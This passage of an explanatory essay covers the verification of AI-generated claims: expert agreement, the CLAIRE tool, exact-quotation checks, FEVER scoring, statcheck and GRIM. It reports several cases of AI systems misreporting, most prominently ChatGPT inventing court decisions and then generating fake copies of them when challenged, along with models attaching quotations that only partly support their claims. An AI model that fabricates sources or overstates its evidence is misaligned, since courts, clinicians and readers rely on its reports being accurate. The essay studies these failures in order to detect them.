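The chance figures are calculated from the published agreement and kappa. Several differences probably contribute to the gap. A summary and its source article are short enough to read in full, so the annotators didn't have to wonder whether a passage 40 pages away resolved the problem. Their question was also easier, because a detail the article didn't support counted as an error even if the article didn't contradict it. Even so, Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 of 1,586 summaries because the annotators couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real.

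### What checkers disagree about

Checkers can read the same passages correctly and still disagree, because they differ in how strictly they interpret the wording. GPT-5 claimed that a book's text contradicted its table of food prices from 1919. The text states that retail prices, with the exception of hog products, wheat and potatoes, "tended to be lower" than an index would predict, but the table shows a higher price for corn meal. Lovering and colleagues present this as a real inconsistency because corn meal isn't among the listed exceptions. Another careful reader could reject the claim because "tended to" allows for exceptions beyond those listed.

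The researchers had a similar dispute when they ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a draft of their own paper. They had written that the best model found 64% of the errors, but also that the best models missed "almost half". Gemini commented that 36% is not almost half. The researchers thought the comment was helpful but defended the phrase, which is still in the paper.

The experts judged 52.5% of the claims to be real inconsistencies. They put about another 14% in a separate category for claims that were helpful but not strict inconsistencies, for example because the text was ambiguous. If one grader counts these as real and another doesn't, they will often disagree even if both understand every document perfectly.

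Written guidelines help, but they don't remove the problem. WikiCollide's annotators had explicit guidelines on rounding, and they attributed the difference between $2 and $1.70 for the old New York subway fare to rounding. But they labelled two dates for the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian as inconsistent. One article puts it in the 28th century BC and another at "c. 2690 BC", which is ten years into the 27th, although "c." (circa) could easily cover ten years.

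Chan and colleagues used a set of sentence pairs, each of which a hundred people had labelled. For 275 pairs, the most common label was "contradiction", but on average only 62% of the annotators chose it, and they were never unanimous. In one pair, one sentence said that the National Football League semifinals "are set" and the other said that "they" couldn't disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy of the hundred annotators saw a contradiction. The set is unusually contentious, so agreement on ordinary pairs would be higher. But a model's claim about a professionally edited report is also more likely than most to be borderline, since the editors have already removed many of the obvious errors.

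Agreement should be higher for errors with a clear right answer. Bianchi and colleagues limited their AI checker to such errors, including wrong calculations, faulty proofs and mismatches between text and tables. A second GPT-5 call filtered the results of the first. People confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes, or 83%, but the researchers don't report how often two people agreed that a mistake was real. Reviewers disagreed with each other and with the AI about which mistakes mattered. The AI marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

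If two experts disagree about 41% of the claims, a precision of 52.5% partly reflects who graded the claims and how they settled their differences. Even if they agree on every verdict after discussion, a different pair of experts might have reached other verdicts.

### CLAIRE and the Wikipedia editors

A system called CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 Wikipedia facts as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of those inconsistencies. For each fact, it searches the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages, using what it has read to choose the next search. It can also look up an unfamiliar term or list people and events with similar names. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be inconsistent and shows a person the evidence.

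Semnani and colleagues designed CLAIRE this way because their early tests suggested that people are good at judging a conflict but slow to find the relevant pages, which agrees with the view behind FIND. They also describe deciding whether a fact conflicts with a set of evidence as much harder than most annotation tasks. That decision can be hard and still take much less time than finding a conflict in millions of articles.

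CLAIRE's scores are not reliable enough to replace the person. The version using GPT-4o classified 69% of the facts in WikiCollide's test set correctly. It would score an inconsistent fact higher than a consistent one about three times in four. A newer model would probably do better.

CLAIRE raised false alarms when it treated different people or things with the same name as one, treated rounded figures as errors, or compared facts from different dates. It also treated beliefs as facts. For example, it sometimes flagged pairs like Alice's belief that the Earth is flat and Bob's belief that it is round, which do not contradict each other. Other false alarms came from translated titles, such as a Japanese album listed as both "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1", and from changes in scholarly opinion. In all of these cases, the quoted words can be accurate even though an assumption used to link them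 is wrong.

Semnani and colleagues tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a CLAIRE browser extension and 30 minutes on a different article without it. Without CLAIRE, they could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight reported feeling more confident.

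This result is encouraging, but it comes from only eight people, so a few unusually quick or slow editors could change it a great deal. The articles came from a pool of ten that the researchers chose because each had several inconsistencies with the rest of Wikipedia. In an ordinary article, the editors would have found fewer real conflicts for each false alarm, and the benefit could have been much smaller. The editors' greater confidence is also not evidence that their verdicts were right.

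Several editors complained about false alarms. "I didn't like how often the tool was wrong," one wrote. Another noticed that CLAIRE treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with Georgian and Renaissance Revival styles, so it flagged every American building in a list of buildings with Palladian influence. An editor who knows about architecture can dismiss all these false claims at once, but only if the tool groups them or the editor notices that they share a wrong assumption.

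### Where the time goes

The best measurement of the time per check comes from WikiCollide, whose 17 annotators, all with graduate degrees, averaged 6.5 minutes per fact. The interface gave them the relevant passages, notes on similar names, and arguments for and against an inconsistency, so they spent most of that time reading the passages, deciding what to assume and reaching a verdict.

At 6.5 minutes per fact, checking the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged would take just under five hours, or about 12 minutes for each of the 23 confirmed inconsistencies. Checking all 700 facts would take about 76 hours, even with the evidence already collected. CLAIRE saves most of that time, but people who check only the flagged facts won't find any inconsistencies it missed. One editor was pleased that the extension had listed 126 possible inconsistencies within a few minutes, but checking those at the same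 pace would take nearly 14 hours.

For financial reports, too, checking an AI's claims is quicker than looking for errors from scratch. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that reviewing the tables in such a report for consistency takes about four hours on average. GPT-5 took about a minute and a half per document. In a separate set of 45 reports in which analysts had already found errors, it made about four claims per report. Checking those claims would be quicker than the full review if each took less than an hour. However, GPT-5 found only 7% of the errors that the analysts had found, and the best model in the original study found 11%. Many of those errors were in sums over long tables. Checking the AI's claims therefore can't replace a full review.

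Some claims take far more than a few minutes to check. In a report a few sentences long, GPT-5 identified what it said was a faulty step in a proof about neural networks that process graphs, and a reviewer on Bianchi's team had to decide whether it was right. A theorem can still be true if one proof of it is faulty, so the reviewer also had to find out how serious the problem was. That took a new counterexample in which the network gave the same output for two different graphs, which the theorem had ruled out.

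Other claims look easy to check until the last step, which is finding out whether something explains the mismatch. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged that the abstract of the FIND paper gives a total of 196 claims about research papers, while a table in the same paper implies about 208. Both quotations are accurate, and so is the arithmetic, since 25 papers with an average of 4.4 claims and 25 with an average of 3.9 make 207.5. But the abstract's total leaves out 12 claims about errors that the papers' authors had already corrected in later versions. The researchers recognised this explanation because they had done the counting. An outsider could confirm both numbers in a minute, but would then have to search the paper for an exclusion that the abstract does not mention.

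In the valve example, too, looking up the two entries is quick. Most of the effort goes into reading the 140 minutes of log between them and finding out whether the log is complete, whether the clocks showed the same time, and what the inspector meant by "open". Finding out what the inspector meant may depend on the memory of someone who has since left the plant.

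## Exact quotations: what they settle and what they leave open

A program can find the two passages and confirm their wording, though it cannot ask a former inspector what "open" meant. For each record, the AI has to return the document's identifier, the passage copied character for character, and the passage's position. For the valve, it would return the name of the control-room log, the text "Valve 12 closed 09:10" and a line number, along with the same details for the inspection sheet. The program looks for both passages and rejects the claim if either is missing. The search takes a fraction of a second, so the program can test every claim before a person sees any of them.

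### How the program searches

For each span, the program goes through these steps:

1. Open the record with the given identifier. If no such record exists, reject the claim.
2. Look for the span at the stated position. If it is there, accept it as exact.
3. Otherwise, search the whole record. If the span occurs once, accept it and correct the position. If it occurs several times, ask the AI which occurrence it means.
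4. If the span doesn't occur, normalise both texts and search again. Label any match "normalised".
5. If the span contains an ellipsis, search for the fragments separately, in order. Label any match "joined".
6. If nothing matches, reject the claim, or send it to a person if the record is a scan.

Normalising text before comparing it removes differences that rarely affect meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, did this when checking quotations in AI answers to clinical questions. Their program converts the quotation and the source to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones, reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and removes bullets and reference markers. Without this step, a line break in the middle of a sentence could make a genuine quotation fail the check.

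Joined fragments are riskier, because genuine pieces can form a sentence that nobody wrote. Zhang and colleagues require the fragments to appear in their original order, but their program ignores any fragment shorter than ten characters. If a rule reads "During inspections operators may open Valve 12 for flushing", the quotation "During inspections … must not … open Valve 12 for flushing" would pass, because "must not" has only eight characters. Few quotations in the experiment used an ellipsis, so this gap hardly affects the results. A stricter program would treat each fragment as a separate span.

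A quotation should come with its position in the record, because the same words can appear more than once. If a crew flushes the line every morning, "Valve 12 closed 09:10" may appear in the log for several days, with the date only at the top of the page, so the words alone don't identify the entry.

Scans cause trouble because the program searches the output of text-recognition software, not the page itself. The software may turn "Valve 12" into "Valve l2", with a letter instead of the digit. If the AI silently corrects this, its quotation matches the page but not the text file, and the program rejects it. If the software misreads 09:10 as 09:40 and the AI copies the wrong time, the program accepts it. A person has to check the image in both cases.

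Some systems accept approximate matches. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FullCite, which divides the number of words two passages share by the number of distinct words across the two, and accepts a score of 0.7 or more. This allows for a misread word, but also for a missing "not". "Valve 12 was closed during the inspection" and "Valve 12 was not closed during the inspection" score 7/8, or 0.875. FullCite replaces the AI's version with the document's own wording, so the reader at least sees genuine text.

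### A genuine quotation can support a false claim

String matching can verify that a quoted passage exists, but not that it means what the claim takes it to mean, or that it still has that meaning in context.

In the valve example, both quotations are genuine and the AI interprets them correctly, but the 10:45 entry shows that the records don't contradict each other.

Other claims of contradiction fail because the quoted words, though accurate, don't establish a conflict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents a fact-checking benchmark of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. It advised annotators not to treat a genuine sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer as a refutation of "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships. The sentence contradicts the claim only if we also assume that a Colombian can't be Canadian.

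A sentence can also lose part of its meaning when a system takes it out of a document. For example, "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" doesn't identify the person or the company on its own. *VeriTrail* (2025) describes a system that traces claims to their sources and therefore gives the judging model the whole source passage, or a summary, instead of the isolated sentence.

### Invented citations in court filings

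Court filings show how much an existence check can catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. According to Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court challenged the lawyers, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated the copies too. A program that checks quotations must therefore search the original records, not copies supplied by the AI.

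In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). Mixon recounts in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. The fake quotations still reached the court. A text search of the cited decisions would have exposed all of them.

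These cases are common. By November 2026, Charlotin's database contained more than 2,000 decisions, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose software checks citations against the more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find.

The software can't tell whether a real case supports the argument. In *Noland*, as quoted in *ai sanctions reach ca* (2025), the court also found that many of the cited cases "do not discuss the topics for which they are cited". Finding this out takes what Hicks calls "a careful read". Even a careful read may not reveal that a later court has overturned the decision, because the original text wouldn't show it. Lawyers check for that in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each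 case. Like the valve log, an overturned decision contains a genuine passage that misleads anyone who doesn't know about a later event.

An existence check is also easy to avoid if it applies only to text in quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false legal statements in the brief. An AI could likewise paraphrase a record, so the program has to reject any claim of contradiction that doesn't include an exact quotation from each record.

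### Verbatim quotations in clinical answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how often genuine quotations support the claims they accompany. They had a model write 222 questions based on four clinical guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and others asked how to discuss treatment with a patient. Another model selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question, so that all 14 models tested answered from the same text. Each model had to write two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short verbatim quotation and the identifier of its section.

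The researchers' software then separated the quotations from the answers, picked out the sentences that made clinical claims, and checked whether each quotation appeared in its section. Finally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the quotations supported each claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it. It received only the question, the claim and the genuine quotations attached to that claim. It judged each claim three times, and the majority verdict counted.

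To test this judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% and the other on 89%, and they agreed with each other on 91%. These rates are much higher than the agreement rate among the financial experts who graded GPT-5's claims of inconsistency. One likely reason is that nobody had to search a long document for a passage that would resolve the apparent contradiction.

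Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Same, counting missing evidence found in the sections | Claims fully supported when the prompt asked for fuller quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
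| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |

The quotations from Opus 5 supported at least part of nearly every claim, but the claims usually added something that wasn't in the quotation. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the preeclampsia, but not the 12 weeks. Of the 401 claims that had a genuine quotation but weren't fully supported by it, 347 had additions like this. Another 40 were stronger than the quotation, for example using "must" where the quotation had "should".

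Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections, it found passages for 316 of the incomplete claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. The 37.1% therefore mainly reflects how well Opus 5 chose its quotations, not how often it invented facts. The figure was about 43% in two repeat runs, and it also depends on the judge, since Grok 4.3 accepted fewer claims than DeepSeek did.

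The quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. A claim of contradiction contains several assertions even when it is short. The two valve quotations support the assertions that the valve was closed at 09:10 and open at 11:30. They don't support the assumptions that link these into a contradiction, so a strict judge would call the claim partially supported even though both quotations are exact.

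The judge in this experiment never saw the text around the quotations, so the scores measure only whether the quoted words support the claim on their own. A guideline might recommend a drug in one sentence and exclude pregnant patients in the next. An answer that quoted only the recommendation could still count as fully supported.

### No credit without the right passages

A system can also reach the right verdict from the wrong passages, which FEVER's scoring rule addresses. For each claim, a system answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". It gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if the verdict is right and it also returns at least one complete set of sentences that justifies it. If the proof needs two sentences and the system returns one, it gets no credit. An answer of "not enough info" needs no evidence.

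The evidence requirement lowers scores considerably. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built gave the right verdict for 50.9% of claims, but only 31.9% with the requirement. In the competition that followed, reported in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), one entry ranked seventh on verdicts alone, with 57.3% correct, but fell to 22nd out of 24 once evidence counted, with a score of 22.9%.

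Those systems are long obsolete, but newer competitions have similar rules. AVeriTeC, in which systems check real-world claims against web pages, counts a verdict only if the evidence scores above a threshold (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) applies the same principle to claims that combine text and images.

Evidence for a contradiction is complete only if it includes a passage from each side. A correct report that the valve records conflict is of little use if it quotes only the log, because the reader still has to find the conflicting passage in the other record. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that enforces this requirement. If the system returns a verdict of conflicting evidence without passages on both sides, a program changes the verdict to "not enough information".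 But the program relies on a model's assessment of which side each passage is on, so it won't detect a passage the model has misread.

Scoring by evidence can penalize a system for returning a valid passage, because nobody has a complete list of the right passages. FEVER's regular annotators found about 72% of the evidence that experts with no time limit found. After the competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 valid sets of evidence that were missing from the answer key, and 87 claims that the key wrongly marked "not enough info".

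FEVER's main score also doesn't penalise irrelevant sentences. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* uses three measures that together take account of them. Let E be the set of sentences that prove the inconsistency and Ê the set that the model returns:

hit = 1 if E ⊆ Ê, otherwise 0

evidence precision = |E ∩ Ê| / |Ê|

evidence recall = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

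Here E ⊆ Ê means that the model returned every sentence in E, E ∩ Ê is the set of sentences in both, and |·| is the number of sentences in a set. A model that quotes the whole document always scores a hit, but its evidence precision is close to zero. A model that quotes only one of the two sentences it needs has perfect precision and 50% recall, but no hit.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on the ContraDoc documents, each of which has one planted contradictory sentence. When it correctly reported a contradiction, it quoted the planted sentence 70% of the time. They then joined documents in pairs, so that each new document had two planted sentences. GPT-4o flagged 88% of these as contradictory but never quoted both planted sentences.

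To find more of the evidence, a program deleted the sentences the model had quoted and queried it again, until it reported nothing more. GPT-4o then quoted both planted sentences in 40% of the joined documents it flagged, but it quoted nearly eight sentences per document instead of two. An extra step to remove irrelevant sentences reduced that number to 2.5, but the share of documents with both planted sentences quoted fell to 6%. A newer model would probably do better, but a longer list of quotations will still take longer to read.

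A reader can't spot a false claim of contradiction by counting its quotations. GPT-4o quoted an average of 2.2 sentences when it wrongly flagged a consistent document and 2.1 when it correctly flagged a contradictory one.

### Copying the words and finding the right ones

Models used to have serious trouble copying text accurately. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) gave models 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a relevant text, and asked for the shortest passages that supported the claim. The models had to retype the passages, while people doing the same task could highlight them. Mixtral 8x7B, the worst model, failed to produce a valid answer for 61.8% of the claims, often because its quotations weren't in the text. The best models in the clinical study made almost no copying errors, but they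 were working in English.

A program can also prevent copying errors. One of FullCite's three methods restricts the model while it is writing a quotation, so that each next piece of text has to continue a passage in the document. The quotation is always verbatim but not always relevant, because the model has to follow the document even where it would have written something else. LongCite, which Zhang and colleagues mention as earlier work, instead trains models to give the numbers of the supporting sentences, which a program can then look up. A wrong number still produces a genuine quotation, but not a useful one.

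Choosing the right passage is harder than choosing the right document. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested FullCite on three sets of questions with two small open models. With approximate matching, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 81 for documents and 62 for passages on general questions, and 49 and 24 on biomedical questions. The models also favoured documents that came first. Each biomedical question came with five documents, and about 82% of the citations were to the first two. A model with this bias could easily miss one half of a contradiction if it were in the last file. Larger models may not have this bias, but users can test for it by reordering the records.

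### How long a quotation should be

A short quotation is quick to read, but it can drop a qualification. Suppose a manual has the rule "Operators must open Valve 12 to flush the line, unless an inspection is in progress". An AI asked for the shortest relevant span might return "Operators must open Valve 12 to flush the line". This appears to conflict with another rule that the valve must stay closed during inspections. A program that checks for exact matches accepts the quotation, but the omitted clause resolves the conflict.

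People don't agree on what the shortest sufficient passage is either. Jarolím and colleagues had two annotators highlight the minimal evidence for each claim, and their choices overlapped with an average F1 of only 48. Two of the models overlapped more with one set of annotations than the other annotators did, although this comparison left out claims where the models gave invalid answers. A program therefore shouldn't reject a quotation just because it starts or ends somewhere a person wouldn't have chosen.

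Asking for longer quotations helps. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues originally asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the quotations became about 27% longer on average. The share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 54.0%, from an average of 41.2% over its three runs with the original prompt. The improvement is worth the extra reading, but nearly half of the claims still lacked full support.

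The program can decide how much text the reader sees, instead of the AI. Once it has found a span, it can highlight it and display the surrounding text directly from the record. It should show at least the whole sentence, which would have been enough to reveal "unless an inspection is in progress". For a policy, it could add the neighbouring clauses.

Neighbouring lines may not be enough for the valve log. The program could show every entry between the times of the two quotations. Showing only those that contain "Valve 12" would make a shorter list, but it would leave out the entry that matters, because that entry calls the valve "V12".

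## Stating the reasoning: calculations, concrete situations and exceptions

A reader who has exact quotations of both valve entries must still work out why the entries conflict. An AI can also explain the conflict, and some kinds of explanation are much easier to check than others. A calculation is the easiest, because anyone can repeat it.

### A mean that cannot exist

Suppose a psychology paper reports that 28 people rated a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean rating of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 145/28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. The mean therefore cannot be 5.19. A reader can confirm this with a calculator in under a minute.

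Brown and Heathers described this check in *The GRIM Test* (2017). GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The mean of n whole numbers is always a multiple of 1/n, so a mean of 28 ratings, reported to two decimal places, can end in only 28 of the 100 pairs of digits. If a typing error replaced the true digits with random ones, the test would catch it about 72% of the time. With 100 or more ratings, every pair is possible, so the test can't detect such errors. Brown and Heathers collected 260 recent articles from leading journals and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 appeared to contain several.

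The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on assumptions that the paper may not state. If one person left the question blank, there were only 27 ratings, and a total of 140 gives 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. If each person rated three films and the paper averaged all 84 answers, a total of 436 also gives 5.19. The mean is also possible if the scale allowed quarter points. An AI that reports the error should therefore state its assumptions that all 28 people answered and that each gave one whole-number rating. The checker can then look for those facts in the description of the experiment instead of rereading the paper.

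The numbers in a calculation must also refer to the right things. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents, in which some figures are real results attached to the wrong thing. A check that only confirms that such a figure appears in the experiment's output will miss the error. For the film ratings, "28" might be the size of a different group. Each number in a claim needs a label, such as "28, the number of people who rated the film", as well as a location.

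### Recomputing p-values

A program called statcheck applies the same idea to statistical tests. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend mainly on the sample size), and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two normally determine the p-value, so statcheck can recompute it. *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The recomputed p-value is .06, which is above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

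To find such cases, statcheck converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format. It then recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, t(28) = 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which seems to conflict with a printed "p < .05". But the 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which would give p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because some of these are below .05, statcheck accepts the result.

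Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read about 258,000 p-values, from 16,695 of the articles. It marked 9.7% of the p-values as inconsistent, and 49.6% of these 16,695 articles had at least one inconsistency. In 12.9% of them, at least one recomputed p-value fell on the other side of the .05 threshold from the reported one. These more serious errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). This difference could come from researchers rounding in their own favour or failing to double-check results they liked, or from journals preferring papers with significant results.

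Like any other contradiction, a mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types F(2,56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03. The printed p-value is correct, but statcheck flags the result because that p-value doesn't match the mistyped F-value.

Even the t(58) example depends on an unstated assumption that the test was two-tailed. If the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-tailed test, the p-value would be half as large, about .03, and the printed result would be right. To allow for this, statcheck searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words and a one-tailed test would explain the mismatch, it accepts the result. But the word may refer to a different test in the article, in which case statcheck accepts a real error.

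### The dispute over false alarms

The researchers behind statcheck also ran it on thousands of published papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on research. One report covered a paper by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt and two co-authors. Schmidt (2016) went through it line by line in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. The program had read 86 of the paper's 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. It had flagged 17 tests in another of his papers, one of them correctly.

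Most of the false alarms had the same cause. When the same people take part in every condition of an experiment, the standard F test can make a result look stronger than it is. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one, which raises the p-value. They customarily print the original degrees of freedom beside the corrected p-value, as Schmidt's paper did in "F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053". Recomputing from the printed degrees of freedom gives .038, so statcheck reported an error that might change the result's significance. The printed numbers and the program's arithmetic were correct, but the recomputation relied on the false assumption that the p-value was uncorrected.

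The same assumption also makes statcheck miss errors. If researchers should have corrected a p-value and didn't, their three numbers still agree, so statcheck doesn't flag the result. Schmidt complained that some researchers were treating a clean report as proof that the statistics were sound. In October 2016, the German Psychological Society objected to the public postings and asked for the incorrect ones to be deleted.

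Nuijten and colleagues mentioned the problem in their original paper but thought it was rare, because only 96 of the articles contained the word "Bonferroni", a common correction, and nine contained "Huynh-Feldt", the one Schmidt used. Schmidt pointed out that two of the 49 articles in the team's own accuracy test used Huynh-Feldt corrections, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if the corrections were as rare as the search suggested. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), Nuijten and her co-authors accepted that corrections were more common than they had estimated. They also showed that corrections did not account for the high error rates in psychology, and put statcheck's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on its settings.

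Schmidt replied that, in the same data, only 60.4% of the flagged results were real errors. Both figures can be right. A comment under Nuijten's article gives the counts: 29 correct flags, 19 false alarms, 5 missed errors and 632 results correctly left unflagged. The program was therefore right on 661 of 685 results, or 96.5%. But only 34 of the 685 results were inconsistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 95% of the time. The 60.4% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to believe a flag.

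*Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) independently compared statcheck's output with hand coding of 252 tests and found a better result.

| | Psychology articles | Security user studies |
|---|---|---|
| Results statcheck could read | 685 | 252 |
| Really inconsistent | 34 (5.0%) | 29 (11.5%) |
| Correctly flagged | 29 | 29 |
| False alarms | 19 | 5 |
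| Share of consistent results wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 85% |

Statcheck was only slightly less prone to false alarms on the security studies. Its precision was higher there mainly because errors were more than twice as common. Three of the five false alarms came from corrections that the program did not recognise, the problem Schmidt had complained about.

The table covers only results the program could read. In the psychology sample it read about 60% of them, and Schmidt estimated that it found about half of all the errors, counting those in the results it could not read. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings and found that it misses results with small departures from APA style, such as a semicolon in place of a comma. It also misread other statistics, including R² (a measure of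 how well a model fits), as chi-square tests and then reported errors in them. Böschen concluded that nobody should use it to look for irregularities.

Statcheck can be useful to authors and journals that follow the APA format, despite its false alarms. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that adopted the program with two similar ones that didn't, using more than 7,000 articles. Statistical inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it. Other changes in editorial policy may explain part of the difference, because the journals chose for themselves whether to use the program. Authors who get a private list of possible errors before publication can dismiss the false alarms themselves.

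A language model could avoid some of these failures, since it can read a result in any format and check the methods section for a correction. It could then have a program do the calculation and report the premises with the answer, for example "two-tailed test; no correction mentioned in the methods section or the table notes". Schmidt could have refuted such a claim by pointing to one sentence of his paper.

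### Which statements the conflict depends on

Many conflicts involve more than three numbers. Databases prevent some of these with integrity constraints, which are rules that every record has to satisfy. For example, a maintenance database might reject any entry that would record a valve as both open and closed at the same time. When a set of facts and constraints can't all hold, it helps little to report only that they conflict, because the cause may be a handful of statements among thousands.

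*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system that narrows the failure down. Let B be background that nobody is questioning, and C the set of constraints under suspicion. The system looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset C\*, which has two properties:

B ∪ C\* cannot all hold

B ∪ (C\* \ {c}) can all hold, for every c in C\*

Here ∪ joins two sets and \ {c} means "with c removed". Every statement in C\* is therefore necessary for the conflict. To find C\*, the system removes the constraints one at a time, putting each one back if the rest no longer conflict without it.

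The same procedure works on the valve records. Let B contain the rule that no valve is open and closed at once, and let C contain six statements:

1. The log's valve was closed at 09:10 by the control-room clock.
2. The inspector's valve was open at 11:30 by the inspector's watch.
3. Both entries concern the same valve.
4. The clock and the watch agree.
5. The valve did not move between 09:10 and 11:30.
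6. A crew tested Pump 3 at 10:00.

The other statements still conflict without the pump test, so it can be left out. Removing any one of the other five ends the conflict, so all five are needed. For instance, if the clock and the watch disagree, the inspection may have happened before the operator closed the valve. The claim depends on exactly these five statements, and showing that any one of them is false refutes it. The 10:45 line refutes it by showing that the valve moved.

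"Minimal" means that every statement in the set is needed for the conflict, though a smaller conflict may exist elsewhere. A large collection may contain several separate conflicts, and the procedure finds only one at a time. Testing statements one by one is also slow, so *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses a faster method called QuickXplain, which splits the collection in half and tests the parts. For a conflict of k statements in a collection of n, the number of tests grows in proportion to k log n instead of n. The method also works when each half is consistent on its own, as with the roster, inspection sheet and site plan that conflict only when read together.

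These guarantees assume that each consistency test gives the right answer. A program can check database constraints correctly, but *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* uses a language model to judge prose. If the model wrongly classifies the remaining statements as conflicting after one is removed, the final list will lack a premise needed for the conflict.

Another option is to translate the prose into logic and test it with a solver. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, which does this for software requirements. If the requirements conflict, the solver returns a conflicting subset. But a sentence may have two reasonable readings, and the translation can adopt one without flagging the other. VERIMED therefore translates each requirement five times and uses the solver to find cases where the translations differ.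 For example, one translation might include exactly 40°C in a temperature range while another excludes it, so the engineers know to clarify the boundary. This comparison won't reveal a mistake that all five translations share.

A list of formulas is also hard to follow for people who don't read logic. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) deals with rules of conduct for machines such as a healthcare robot and a forest-monitoring drone. A formal checker finds the conflict, and a language model turns the checker's output into a scenario in which the rules clash and suggests two fixes. The scenario is a witness situation, and someone who knows robots or patients doesn't need to follow the logic to judge whether it could happen.

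### VeriSpec and OpenAI's rules for its models

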